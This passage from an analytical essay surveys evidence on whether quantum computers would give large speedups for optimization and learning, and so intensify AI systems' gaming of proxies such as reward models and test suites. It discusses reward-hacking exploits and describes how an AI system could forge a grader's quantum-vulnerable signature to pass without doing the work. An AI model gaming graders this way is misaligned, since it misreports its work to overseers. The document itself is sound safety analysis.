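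Wu and Yang (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantages for decoded quantum interferometry in the streaming setting*, proved a different advantage, in memory, without using a black box. In their version, the acceptable values arrive one at a time, and the polynomial's derivatives have to be acceptable as well as its values. A quantum algorithm reads the stream once and satisfies 93% of the constraints, using memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the stream's length. Any classical algorithm that satisfies 76% needs memory that grows as a power of the length, even if it rereads the stream many times and has unlimited computing time. The bound doesn't apply to a classical computer that can store the whole stream, and AI developers rarely have trouble storing the data they use to define a proxy.

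DQI looks much weaker on problems without algebraic structure. In *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (2026), Augustino, Chakrabarti and colleagues at JPMorganChase studied random instances in which each constraint involves only a few variables. The usual decoders for such instances are local, meaning they estimate each symbol from nearby constraints. The team proved that local decoders stop working at a particular threshold. Statistical physics predicts that simple classical sampling methods remain fast up to the same threshold, so the team expects no exponential advantage.

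Their simulations support this. Simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random local changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, beat the limit for DQI with local decoders in every setting they tried. DQI can beat simulated annealing with some efficient decoders that use the whole instance at once, but classical algorithms that process the instance similarly reach about the same scores.

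The result is even less encouraging for MaxCut, the task of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. According to *Quantum-Classical Hybrid Methods for Optimization* (2026), Ojas Parekh showed that if the standard version of DQI beats a random division by a constant margin on a family of networks, a classical computer can solve MaxCut exactly on those networks in polynomial time.

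### Which optimization problems qualify

The widest survey of larger speedups is Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues' *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), whose contributors include researchers at Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase. It covers problems with good evidence that the computation needed by the best known classical algorithm grows faster than the square of that needed by the quantum algorithm. It excludes speedups that exist only for black boxes, such as Yamakawa and Zhandry's. The table lists its main entries that involve optimization.

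| Problem | Evidence of a speedup | Structure it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal polynomial intersection | Exponential, against known classical methods | A code with a fast decoder, about half of all values acceptable, and more points than coefficients |
| Random k-SAT | About 1.11ⁿ steps against 1.25ⁿ for 8-SAT, from theory and simulations | Just enough conditions that solutions are about to disappear |
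| Planted inference | Up to quartic, with a rigorous quantum algorithm | A hidden signal that leaves faint traces in many measurements |
| Exact optimization by the short-path method | Somewhat beyond quadratic in some cases | A quantum state that is easy to reach and already favors the best solutions |

k-SAT generalizes 3SAT to conditions that each involve k variables. Its speedup is only just beyond quadratic. At 100 variables, the classical figure of 1.25ⁿ is about 4.9 billion, and the quantum figure of 1.11ⁿ is about 34,000, whose square is 1.2 billion. The comparison depends on one classical program, so a modest improvement to that program would reduce the speedup to quadratic. Goh and Müller (2026), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, describe earlier findings on the same quantum method as a quadratic speedup at best.

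Planted inference is a better-supported case. In one version, someone chooses a secret string of n bits and reveals the parities of many small groups of them, with some of the parities wrong. The standard classical method looks for the string's effect in a matrix with about n^ℓ rows, which takes about n^ℓ steps, where ℓ is larger when the signal is fainter. The quantum method takes about n^(ℓ/4) steps, multiplied by a polynomial factor. Amplitude amplification halves the exponent, and a "guiding state" halves it again. The quantum computer builds this state from the revealed parities, so it overlaps with the answer much more than a random state would.

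Better classical algorithms have since reduced some of these advantages. Kammerlander and colleagues report one that cuts the parity speedup from quartic to quadratic when the groups are large enough. For some of the short-path problems, François Le Gall and Suguru Tamaki found a classical search with better proven running times than the published quantum ones. They noticed that the quantum method works because good solutions are concentrated around the best one, which also helps a classical search that starts nearby. The short-path method still has an advantage on some other problems, including finding the largest set of unconnected nodes in certain dense networks.

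The compendium advises starting from a problem with a known quantum advantage and looking for real tasks that match it. According to the compendium, the reverse rarely works because most real problems lack the required structure. The matches can also be narrow. In *Discovering New Problems for Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026), AI agents searched for new uses of DQI by proposing problems, building decoders for the promising ones and attacking them with classical methods. Two candidates survived, and one was another polynomial problem, built from discrete logarithms, a number-theoretic function that quantum computers are already known to calculate quickly.

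### Annealing and QAOA

A commenter on Sevilla and Moreno's paper expected quantum annealing to matter more than Grover's algorithm. Annealing can be applied to problems that have no code or period. The machine starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple system, then slowly changes the system until its energy represents the objective. If the change is slow enough, the machine ends in the best solution, but on hard problems this can take exponentially long.

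The quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA) breaks the same process into p layers. Each layer first rotates the amplitude of every candidate by an angle proportional to its score, then mixes the amplitudes of neighboring candidates. The programmer tunes the size of each step. With enough layers, QAOA can imitate annealing, so it can also find an exact optimum.

The best theoretical evidence for annealing comes from artificial problems. Kramer and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that a form of annealing can beat every classical algorithm by more than a polynomial factor in a black-box setting. For common problems, Hadfield's *Quantum Approximation Complexity of Classical Optimization Problems* (2026) lists annealing among the methods that still lack a proven guarantee on the quality of their answers.

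QAOA's guarantees for MaxCut on networks where every node has three links are weaker than the classical ones. One layer achieves at least 0.6924 of the best possible cut on average, and two layers achieve 0.7559. A classical algorithm guarantees 0.9326. With 17 layers, QAOA cuts about 0.897 of the links, but only in networks with no loops shorter than 36 links.

More layers might help on problems where classical methods get stuck. In some problems, the near-optimal solutions form clusters that are far apart, with nothing nearly as good in between. Theorists call this the overlap gap property, and it blocks many algorithms that improve a solution through small changes. It also blocks QAOA on sparse problems if the number of layers grows only logarithmically with problem size.

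Goh and Müller simulated deeper circuits on such instances and found that QAOA could get past the barrier. Their data fitted superpolynomial growth in the number of layers better than polynomial growth. If that pattern holds, QAOA can pass the barrier, but not efficiently. However, the instances had only 15 variables, so a laptop could check all 32,768 possible solutions almost instantly. Simulations this small are weak evidence about how QAOA performs on large problems.

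QAOA's most favorable numbers are for 8-SAT, and much of that gain comes from amplitude amplification. By itself, 14-layer QAOA takes about 1.23ⁿ steps, barely better than the classical 1.25ⁿ. Amplification then reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. Kammerlander and colleagues also mention simulations in which QAOA combined with quantum minimum finding (maximum finding with the scores reversed) scaled better than the best general-purpose classical method on a problem about binary sequences. The improvement stopped growing as the researchers added layers, possibly because of how they chose the settings.

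### What the Unique Games proof rules out

These results all concern particular kinds of instance. A separate question is whether a quantum computer could guarantee better approximate solutions on every instance of a common problem. OpenAI's AI settled much of this question in October 2026 by proving the Unique Games Conjecture.

In a unique game, each node of a network must receive one of a fixed set of labels, and each link has a rule that matches every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some labeling satisfies every rule, it can be found easily by trying each label for one node and following the links. The unique games conjecture was that the problem becomes hard as soon as a few rules have to fail. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the version OpenAI proved, in which a fast classical procedure converts any 3SAT problem into a unique game. If the 3SAT problem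 has a solution, some labeling satisfies nearly all the rules. If it has none, every labeling satisfies only a small fraction of them. These two fractions can be made as close to 100% and 0% as one likes.

A quantum computer that could reliably tell these two kinds of game apart would therefore solve 3SAT efficiently. Any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, can be converted into 3SAT, so NP would lie inside BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently. Most researchers believe that NP does not lie inside BQP, though nobody has proved this.

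Earlier work had already linked unique games to many other problems, including MaxCut. A classical algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 0.8786 of the best possible cut. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) explains that previous theorems ruled out efficient guarantees only above 16/17, or about 0.941. The Unique Games Conjecture, if true, also rules out those between 0.8786 and 16/17. *Complexity Barriers to State Preparation in Quantum Approximate Optimization* (2026) applies the argument to quantum computers and concludes that one that efficiently guaranteed more than 0.8786 on every network would put NP inside BQP.

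In a paper dated October 5, 2026, before OpenAI released the proof, Hadfield listed as an open question whether quantum computers could give better worst-case guarantees for MaxCut. The answer is now no, assuming that NP is not inside BQP. A theorem by Prasad Raghavendra extends the same kind of limit to essentially every problem that asks for as many small constraints as possible to be satisfied, and a classical algorithm already reaches that limit. Researchers are still working out the exact limits. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* that no efficient classical algorithm can guarantee 0.8742 of the optimum when constraints involve up to five variables. Because the conversions behind that result run on an ordinary computer, the limit should also apply to quantum computers, provided NP is not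 inside BQP.

Worst-case limits don't prevent a quantum advantage on structured instances. In an extreme example from Hadfield, the task is to find a number whose powers leave as many different remainders as possible when divided by a given number N. For N = 35, the maximum is 12, which the number 2 achieves. A quantum computer can find the best answer for any N. A classical algorithm that always came within a polynomial factor of the best answer could also factor large numbers efficiently.

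### Does an AI proxy have the right structure?

None of these works tests a real AI proxy against the conditions for a larger speedup, so the rest of the argument is inference.

A neural reward model seems a poor match for DQI. DQI needs a score that counts many separate constraints, each of which depends on a single sum of the output's symbols. A reward model instead passes the whole output through many layers that mix the symbols nonlinearly. Any function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities, but for an output of 1,000 bits that sum could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. Those terms would also have to form a code with a fast decoder. If an approximation with a manageable number of small parities worked, it would probably look more like the random instances on which simulated annealing did well than like a Reed–Solomon code.

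Periods are just as unlikely, because training a reward model on people's preferences does nothing to make its scores repeat exactly when an output changes in some fixed way. Training does usually make the scores change fairly smoothly with the network's internal values, but classical gradient methods already exploit this.

Planted inference is a closer analogy, because an exploit is a kind of hidden signal. But the quartic speedup works only because the secret string slightly affects every measurement, which lets the quantum computer build its guiding state. A strange phrase that a reward model overrates may leave no trace in the scores of ordinary outputs. Finding it would then be an unstructured search, for which the quantum speedup is quadratic. If the phrase does leave a trace, a quantum method might gain more, but someone would first have to show how to build the guiding state and that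 classical training would not find the phrase by following the same trace.

A test suite looks more like a constraint problem, since its score is the number of tests that a program passes. But each test runs the whole program, so changing one character can alter every result. The exceptions are tests whose content has mathematical structure that a quantum algorithm can exploit. Hadfield describes a problem in which the score is the share of labels in a sample that a rule predicts correctly, much like accuracy on a test set. Always guessing the more common label scores at least half. A quantum computer can find a perfect rule by computing a discrete logarithm, while a classical algorithm guaranteed to beat half of the best possible score by any fixed margin would break a standard cryptographic assumption.

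Quantum computers could also exponentially speed up gaming itself when a grader relies on vulnerable cryptography. Suppose a grader accepts any result with a valid digital signature, and the signature is secure only if factoring is hard. A system with access to a large enough quantum computer could forge the signature and pass without doing the work. Developers could fix this flaw by replacing one component, the signature scheme, with one designed to resist quantum attack.

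A proxy may have structure that allows a speedup beyond quadratic even if no one has found it. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem doesn't rule this out, because finding a high-scoring output is a search problem and a proxy's scores aren't random. Still, every established speedup beyond quadratic depends on a specific feature that can be checked for. A quadratic speedup is therefore a reasonable assumption for a general reward model or test suite, with a separate check for any proxy that contains number theory, polynomial codes or older public-key cryptography.

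Simulators are a different case because a quantum computer might speed up the proxy instead of the search. Kammerlander and colleagues list possible exponential speedups for simulating quantum systems and very large networks of masses and springs, although they note recent doubts about the claimed advantage in chemistry. If a developer scored candidate drugs with such a simulation, each query could become much faster, and the developer could run many more of them. The simulation might also become more accurate, so the proxy would have fewer errors for the extra search to exploit.

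## Learning from data: what dequantization and lower bounds leave

Developers optimize AI systems by training as well as by search, so Premise 2 depends on learning too. For about ten years, researchers had reason to hope that quantum computers would speed up some kinds of learning exponentially.

### Linear equations stored in amplitudes

The optimism began with HHL, an algorithm for linear equations introduced in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008). It applies to systems of the form Ax = b, where A is a known N-by-N matrix, b is a known list of N numbers and x is an unknown list. Fitting a linear model to data means solving a system like this. An ordinary computer needs at least N steps just to write down x, whereas HHL's running time grows with the logarithm of N.

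HHL stores the entries of b as the amplitudes of log₂N qubits, so 40 qubits are enough for a trillion entries. It then splits b into parts along the eigenvectors of A, the directions that A stretches without turning. Dividing each part by its eigenvalue, the factor by which A stretches it, gives x. Suppose b has two equal parts, with eigenvalues 1 and 1/2. Then x should contain twice as much of the part with eigenvalue 1/2. A quantum computer can't directly double an amplitude, so HHL adds an extra qubit whose outcome 1 has amplitude 1/2 for the part with eigenvalue 1 and amplitude 1 for the other part. Measuring the extra qubit gives 1 with probability 62.5%, and when it does, the remaining qubits hold the two parts in the right proportions.

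The number of steps is roughly

log N × s²κ²/ε,

where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row, κ (the condition number) is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the error. A good classical method takes about Ns√κ log(1/ε) steps if all the eigenvalues are positive. With s = 10, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, a system of a million equations takes about 2 billion quantum steps but only 460 million classical ones. For a trillion equations, the figures are 4 billion and 460 trillion. Later versions of HHL depend less steeply on κ, but the advantage still comes from the size of the system.

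These formulas leave out the time needed to load the input and read the output. The usual plan is to read b from QRAM, the memory that Spiropulu and Neven called aspirational. The output is a quantum state, and measuring it returns one position in x, with probability proportional to the square of the entry there. Reading every entry would take at least N runs, which would cancel the exponential speedup. HHL is therefore better suited to drawing a sample from x or estimating a summary, such as the total weight of certain entries.

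In *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, Aaronson pointed out that a list is easy to load into amplitudes when no small group of entries is much larger than the rest, but that this evenness also makes classical random sampling work well. For example, a quantum method can decide which of two clusters a new item belongs to in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. When the loading is easy, classical sampling can do the same in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², so the speedup is quadratic rather than exponential.

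Some exponential speedups from HHL are probably real. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can take the form of a linear system that HHL solves, so a classical algorithm that always matched HHL could simulate every quantum computer. But as Aaronson observed, the linear systems in this proof are extremely artificial, so the proof gives little evidence about the systems that arise in machine learning.

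### A recommendation system and a classical rival

In *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, Kerenidis and Prakash (2016) found a task that avoided most of these objections. A shop has a table of which customers like which products, with most entries missing. With 100 million customers and a million products, the table might have 100 trillion entries. Customers tend to fall into a small number of types, so a matrix of low rank k, perhaps 100, approximates the table well. To make a recommendation, the shop needs only one product that the customer will probably like, and a quantum measurement can supply one.

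Their algorithm samples a product from the customer's row of the low-rank approximation without writing out the row. Its running time grows polynomially with k but only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size. All classical methods then known took time polynomial in the table's size. John Preskill warned in *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018) that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer couldn't do as well.

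Ewin Tang tried to find such an argument and instead found a fast classical algorithm, described in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). The algorithm starts from the data structure that Kerenidis and Prakash used to load rows into amplitudes. For each row, the structure is a tree with the squares of the entries at the bottom, and each node above holds the sum of the two below it. A quantum computer can follow all the branches in superposition to prepare the row as a quantum state. A classical computer can follow one path down the tree at random, choosing left or right in proportion to the stored sums. For a million products, that takes about 20 choices.

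The classical walk picks each entry with probability proportional to its square, which is also the probability of seeing that entry when measuring the quantum state. This is called length-squared sampling, and it makes some calculations on very long lists fast. For example, the inner product of (3, 4) and (1, 1) is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7. To estimate it, a computer samples the first position with probability 9/25 or the second with probability 16/25. It then divides the second list's entry at that position by the first list's entry and multiplies by 25. The result is 8.33 or 6.25, and the average weighted by probability is exactly 7. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy depends on the lists' norms and their inner product, not on how many entries they have.

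Tang's algorithm samples a small set of rows, uses them to find the main patterns in the table, estimates a few inner products for the customer, and then samples a product. Its running time, like that of the quantum algorithm, grows only logarithmically with the size of the table. Finding a classical algorithm that removes a claimed quantum advantage in this way is called dequantization. Tang concluded that a fair comparison should give the classical algorithm length-squared sampling whenever the quantum algorithm can load data into amplitudes quickly.

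The original classical algorithm was too slow to use. Its bound on running time grows as the twelfth power of the rank, so a rank of 100 contributes a factor of 10²⁴, ten billion times the number of entries in the table. Tang expected later work to reduce the exponents. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (2019) adds that direct calculation is so fast that sampling helps only on problems of very high dimension. The theoretical point still stands, because the exponential speedup had come from comparing a quantum computer that had a special data structure with classical computers that lacked one.

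Dequantization has continued to spread. *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (Isogai, Murao and Yamasaki, 2026) dequantizes a method for choosing random features, which are simple functions of the data that a linear model can combine. Earlier techniques didn't apply because a classical computer couldn't sample from the full matrix that the method has to invert. However, the matrix is a product, and sampling from one of its factors was enough to find the few rows and columns that mattered. The new classical running time is polynomial, but it contains the 18th power of a quantity that appears only to the first power in the quantum running time.

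### The quartic gap

Dequantization removed exponential speedups but left open the size of the remaining polynomial ones. By 2023, researchers had reduced the number of classical queries needed to solve linear systems with length-squared sampling to about ρ⁴, at a fixed condition number and accuracy. Quantum algorithms need about ρ queries. If the classical exponent had kept falling to 2, the quantum speedup would have been only quadratic.

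Here ρ is the normalized Frobenius norm, which is a matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. ρ² is roughly the number of directions that the matrix stretches substantially. For example, a matrix that stretches N directions equally and flattens the rest to zero has ρ² = N.

In October 2026, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues proved in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* that the exponent can't fall below 4 in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main result. Unlike most lower bounds in quantum computing, which limit quantum computers, this one limits classical computers and so favors the quantum side. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

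| ρ | Quantum queries | Classical queries | Rows in the hardest matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million |

The hard matrices contain an n-by-n block of entries that all have the same known size but unknown signs. Length-squared sampling depends only on the sizes, so it reveals nothing about the signs, and each classical query reveals at most one. Every entry in one large part of the solution depends on all n² signs, so a classical algorithm must read a large share of them before it can sample correctly. A quantum query can apply all the signs to a superposition at once. The useful part of the resulting state starts with a probability of about 1/n, and amplitude amplification raises it in about √n rounds. Since ρ² is proportional to n, the task takes about ρ quantum queries or ρ⁴ classical ones.

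The same gap holds for several standard tools of machine learning, including least squares, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and finding a data set's main direction of variation. But it holds only for accurate sampling. In one worked case with a condition number of at most 10.5, the bound applies to algorithms whose output probabilities are within about 1.2% of the correct ones in total. Estimating a single number can be much easier. An algorithm can estimate the largest eigenvalue of the matrices used in the main-direction result to within 0.01 without making any queries.

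The count also leaves out the steps needed to build the data structure, for both the quantum and classical algorithms. This matters a great deal for the hardest matrices, which have about ρ⁴ unknown entries, because loading them takes about as many steps as the classical algorithm needs to solve the problem. At ρ = 100, that is around 100 million entries, which a laptop can read in about a second. The quantum algorithm could save time overall only if someone loaded the matrix once and then asked many different questions about it.

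A large speedup here also need not increase gaming. Least squares has a single best fit, and if a classical computer already finds it, a quantum computer can't find a better one. Any effect on gaming would come from fitting models to data that had been too large to use, or from using the time saved for other optimization. Training a large reward model also takes more than solving one linear system, because its layers are nonlinear.

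### What QRAM would have to be like

The last three sections assume that a quantum computer can look up stored data in superposition with as few resources as an ordinary computer needs to read its memory. Jaques and Rattew distinguish two designs in *QRAM*. An active QRAM, such as one built from error-corrected gates, needs outside control during each lookup. A passive one needs no further control or energy once a lookup begins.

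The control hardware needed to run a billion cells of active QRAM could instead serve as a huge parallel classical computer. Jaques and Rattew prove that this alternative removes most of the quantum advantage in linear algebra as problems grow, although the details depend on the architecture. Similarly, Aaronson had already pointed out that a classical computer with one processor for every stored number can solve N linear equations in about log²N steps.

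This argument would not apply to passive QRAM, but every proposal that Jaques and Rattew examined fell short in some way. They conclude that a passive QRAM that needs few resources and works at large scale is unlikely with existing proposals, though not provably impossible. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) also lists underdeveloped QRAM among the obstacles to useful quantum deep learning, and says that other algorithms with large theoretical advantages apply only to special cases.

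### An exponential saving in memory

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) introduced quantum oracle sketching, which builds coherent queries from a stream of ordinary data without storing the data. Suppose a function labels each of 1,000 inputs 0 or 1, and the computer receives 100,000 random examples. Each time it sees an input labeled 1, it rotates the phase of that input's amplitude by a hundredth of a half turn, then discards the example. Each input labeled 1 appears about 100 times, so its rotations add up to roughly a half turn, which is the phase flip that Grover's algorithm and many others need.

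With N possible inputs, one query with error ε takes about N/ε examples, and an algorithm that makes Q queries takes about NQ²/ε. Because the number of examples grows with the square of Q, the method can't speed up unstructured search. Grover's algorithm makes about √N queries, so it would need on the order of N² examples, while a classical computer could find the marked item by checking each of the N inputs once. Zhao and colleagues show that the memory advantage requires a better-than-quadratic speedup in queries.

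Linear algebra can meet that requirement. In classification, a machine learns a rule from N labeled examples, each described by D features, and uses it to label new ones. The quantum computer processes N examples, up to logarithmic factors, with memory that grows only as a power of log D. A classical machine whose memory grows as D⁰·⁹⁹ can't do the same from that many examples, however long it computes. A similar theorem covers dimension reduction, which summarizes each example by a few numbers. Training produces a small classical model that can then be used without a quantum computer.

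The team also estimated the savings on real data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Based on simulations, they predict that the quantum algorithm would need fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits to match classical methods that store between ten thousand and a million times as many numbers. The comparison covers general-purpose classical methods rather than ones designed for each data set.

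In these tasks, the quantum computer saves memory but doesn't optimize harder. It fits the same kind of classifier to the same objective, so any errors in that objective remain, and it pushes behavior no further toward high proxy scores than a classical machine with enough memory would. It isn't necessarily faster either. Its running time is still at least proportional to the amount of data, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer able to store everything takes comparable time in theory and may be faster in practice.

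The saving could still matter to a developer limited by memory. Some scientific instruments produce more data than anyone can store. In other cases, the data keep changing while the rule behind them stays roughly the same. Zhao and colleagues prove that classical machines without enough memory then need superpolynomially more examples. A company that recommends videos might use clicks as a proxy for what viewers value. If viewers' habits changed faster than its computers could track, a memory-saving method might let it predict clicks more accurately and so pursue a flawed proxy more effectively. The same method could also improve a proxy by letting a developer train it on more human judgments than would fit in memory.

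### How many examples a learner needs

The supply of human judgments to train on limits how accurate a reward model can be. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, proved that in general a quantum computer can reduce the number of training examples needed by at most a constant factor.

Their result uses the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If one rule in the family is perfectly correct, a learner needs about d/ε examples to find a rule with error below ε, whatever the distribution of inputs. If no rule is perfect, as is likely with human preferences, the learner needs about d/ε² examples to find a rule whose error is within ε of the best rule's. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 100,000 examples in the first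 case and 10 million in the second, ignoring constants.

Arunachalam and de Wolf gave the quantum learner an advantage that real data sets don't offer. Each of its examples was a superposition of all possible inputs with their labels, and the squared amplitudes matched the inputs' probabilities. To see why this helps so little, suppose one very common input has a known label, while d rare inputs have unknown labels and together appear with probability 4ε. To get its error below ε, the learner must determine roughly three quarters of the rare labels. A classical example includes a rare label with probability only 4ε. A quantum example contains them all, but with such small amplitudes that it yields at most about ε log(d/ε) bits of information.

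This argument alone does not rule out a logarithmic advantage. Arunachalam and de Wolf ruled it out with a different proof, and *Optimal lower bounds for Quantum Learning via Information Theory* (2023) later reached the same bounds with a refined version of the information argument.

There are exceptions when the distribution of inputs is known. If a hidden rule adds up certain bits of an n-bit input and reports whether the sum is odd, and all inputs are equally likely, a classical learner needs about n examples, while a single quantum example identifies the rule half the time. Learning time can also differ even when the number of examples needed doesn't. Servedio and Gortler found a family of rules that a quantum computer can learn quickly from ordinary examples, but a classical computer can't unless factoring is easy for classical computers. They also showed that when learners can choose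 which inputs to ask about, much as an optimizer can probe a reward model, the numbers of quantum and classical questions needed are polynomially related.

Human judgments are ordinary records, and loading a million of them into a superposition adds no information. Quantum computing could therefore make search faster without making the proxy more accurate. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, a quantum computer could raise the optimization budget but not the number of comparisons, so a developer who used all of the extra budget would be more likely to optimize further than the data can support.

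### Why faster gradients add little

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. The gradient shows how the loss, or error score, would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly, and the computer repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A quantum computer might speed this up by taking fewer steps or less time per step.

Garg, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *No quantum speedup over gradient descent for non-smooth convex optimization*, studied how many steps optimization takes. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so moving downhill always leads toward the true minimum. A non-smooth convex function may have sharp corners. If the function's slope is at most G and the minimum lies within a distance R of the starting point, gradient descent gets within ε of the minimum value in (GR/ε)² steps, regardless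 of the number of parameters. With G = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps.

The paper first shows that the functions normally used to prove this classical limit are easy for a quantum computer, which needs only about GR/ε queries to minimize them, or 100 in this case. It then constructs a harder family, in which the algorithm could have predicted the answer to almost any query, so even a quantum computer needs about (GR/ε)² queries. The construction requires roughly 100 million parameters for the example above, which is small for a modern language model.

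This theorem concerns worst-case convex functions, and training a neural network is not a convex problem, so quantum speedups for particular networks remain possible. Speedups are known for convex problems with few parameters. Garg and colleagues describe earlier quantum algorithms for finding the best point in an n-dimensional convex region when the algorithm can only check whether a given point is inside it. These algorithms reduced the number of queries from about n² to about n.

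Speeding up each step looks more promising at first. A simple way to measure a gradient is to change one parameter at a time and re-evaluate the function, which takes a billion and one evaluations for a billion parameters. A quantum algorithm can estimate the whole gradient with a number of coherent queries that barely grows with the number of parameters. It evaluates the function on a superposition of nearby points and uses interference to extract the slopes in all directions at once.

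But developers use backpropagation, which finds the slope for every parameter in a single backward pass instead of changing parameters one at a time. For a calculation made of additions and multiplications, computing the full gradient never takes more than five times as many operations as computing the function itself. Replacing backpropagation with quantum estimation could therefore save a factor of about five at most, and it would save nothing unless a coherent query took less computation than five ordinary evaluations.

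Quantum gradient estimation probably offers little advantage for proxies for which nobody has a gradient. A coherent query requires the developer to have the function as a circuit, and someone who has the circuit can usually apply automatic differentiation to it on an ordinary computer. A suite of pass-or-fail tests is harder to differentiate because a small change usually leaves the score exactly the same, but that would hinder quantum estimation too.

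### Quantum models and classical stand-ins

Another approach replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit. Some of the circuit's gates depend on the input, and others have settings that a classical computer tunes during training. The model's output is the average result of measuring the circuit many times. Researchers call these variational models, and they have attracted attention because small versions can run on today's noisy machines.

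Models built from parameterized quantum circuits can be hard to train. In a common failure called a barren plateau, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the circuit gains qubits. If a typical slope is 2⁻ⁿ for n qubits, telling it apart from measurement noise takes about 4ⁿ runs, or around a trillion for 20 qubits. A model with this problem would be a weak optimizer of any proxy, however many functions it could represent.

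Restricting the circuit can make training easier, but it may also let a classical computer do the same job. Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions*, sort circuits by what a classical computer can do with them. For some circuits, it can calculate the output directly from the settings. One method for doing this works on circuits made mostly of Clifford gates, which are easy to simulate, plus t gates that are harder to simulate. The number of terms to calculate grows as 4ᵗ, so ten of the harder gates take about a million terms and fifty take about 10³⁰.

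For other circuits, every setting corresponds to some function that a classical computer could evaluate quickly, but working out which function may be difficult. A developer can skip that step by training a surrogate, a classical model that includes all the functions the circuit can produce, directly on the same data. Masot-Llima and colleagues describe this as dequantization without simulation. A third group of circuits has no known classical shortcut, and any large advantage for variational models would have to come from this group.

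In *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning*, Chang and Cerezo (2025) likewise find that, across the field, quantum learners have proven advantages on contrived tasks, while dequantization has eliminated several hoped-for advantages on practical problems. The clearest practical gains involve quantum data, such as the states produced in physics experiments, rather than classical data such as text, code and human ratings.

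### Reinforcement learning

Researchers have proposed quantum versions of reinforcement learning too. Quantum Q-learning trains a variational circuit to estimate the total future reward of each action, where Osei's cleaning robot used a neural network. It has provable advantages in some artificial environments and promising results in simulations, but no proven advantage on a practical problem.

*Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Grasa, Jerbi and colleagues, 2026) presents a first step toward a classical replacement for quantum Q-learning. Its algorithm starts with a rough estimate of each action's value. It then repeatedly adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best next action and fits a new function to those totals. The functions it can fit include every function the quantum circuit could represent. Under certain conditions,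 the algorithm uses polynomial time and data to find a policy almost as good as the best available to quantum Q-learning.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. A small number of patterns must account for most of what the circuit can represent, the true action values must match those patterns, and a classical computer must be able to efficiently calculate the similarity between any two inputs. Under these conditions, an exponential quantum advantage is impossible, but a polynomial one is still possible. The theorem doesn't show that a quantum advantage exists whenever the conditions fail.

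The proof also assumes that the learner can draw states and actions uniformly at random, as if it had already explored thoroughly and kept a record. This skips the stage at which an agent would usually discover an exploit. Some exploits, unlike covering dirt with a rug, might require a long and unlikely sequence of actions, and an agent that had never tried the sequence would have no record of it to learn from.

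Finding a rare, high-scoring sequence of actions is a search problem, and amplitude amplification could solve it with quadratically fewer tries if the agent can query its environment coherently. Many early proposals for quantum reinforcement learning assume that it can. Such queries could be possible in a simulator, but not in a real kitchen or a conversation with a customer. The speedup would apply whether the sequence was an ingenious solution or an exploit.

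## What it costs to evaluate a proxy on a quantum computer

Premise 3 is that the speedup survives on real machines and with real proxies. Counting queries can't test this premise, because a developer might be unable to query a proxy in superposition at all, or doing so might take enough extra resources to cancel the savings from using fewer queries.

### Which proxies can run as reversible circuits

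Amplitude amplification uses the proxy to flip the signs of high-scoring outputs, then reflects the state about its starting point. To do the reflection, the machine runs the output generator backward, flips one sign and runs the generator forward again. Both the generator and the proxy must therefore be reversible circuits.

Ordinary programs aren't reversible because they discard information. If a program adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, nobody can recover the two numbers from the result. A reversible version keeps its inputs, copies out the answer and then runs backward to clear its intermediate values. *Quantum policy gradient algorithms* (2022) notes that this conversion works for any policy a classical computer can calculate, which includes a language model choosing its next word. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Quantum Reinforcement Learning with Logarithmic Worst-Case Regret*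 (2023) has a similar rule for environments, which covers any task that someone can write as a computer program with source code.

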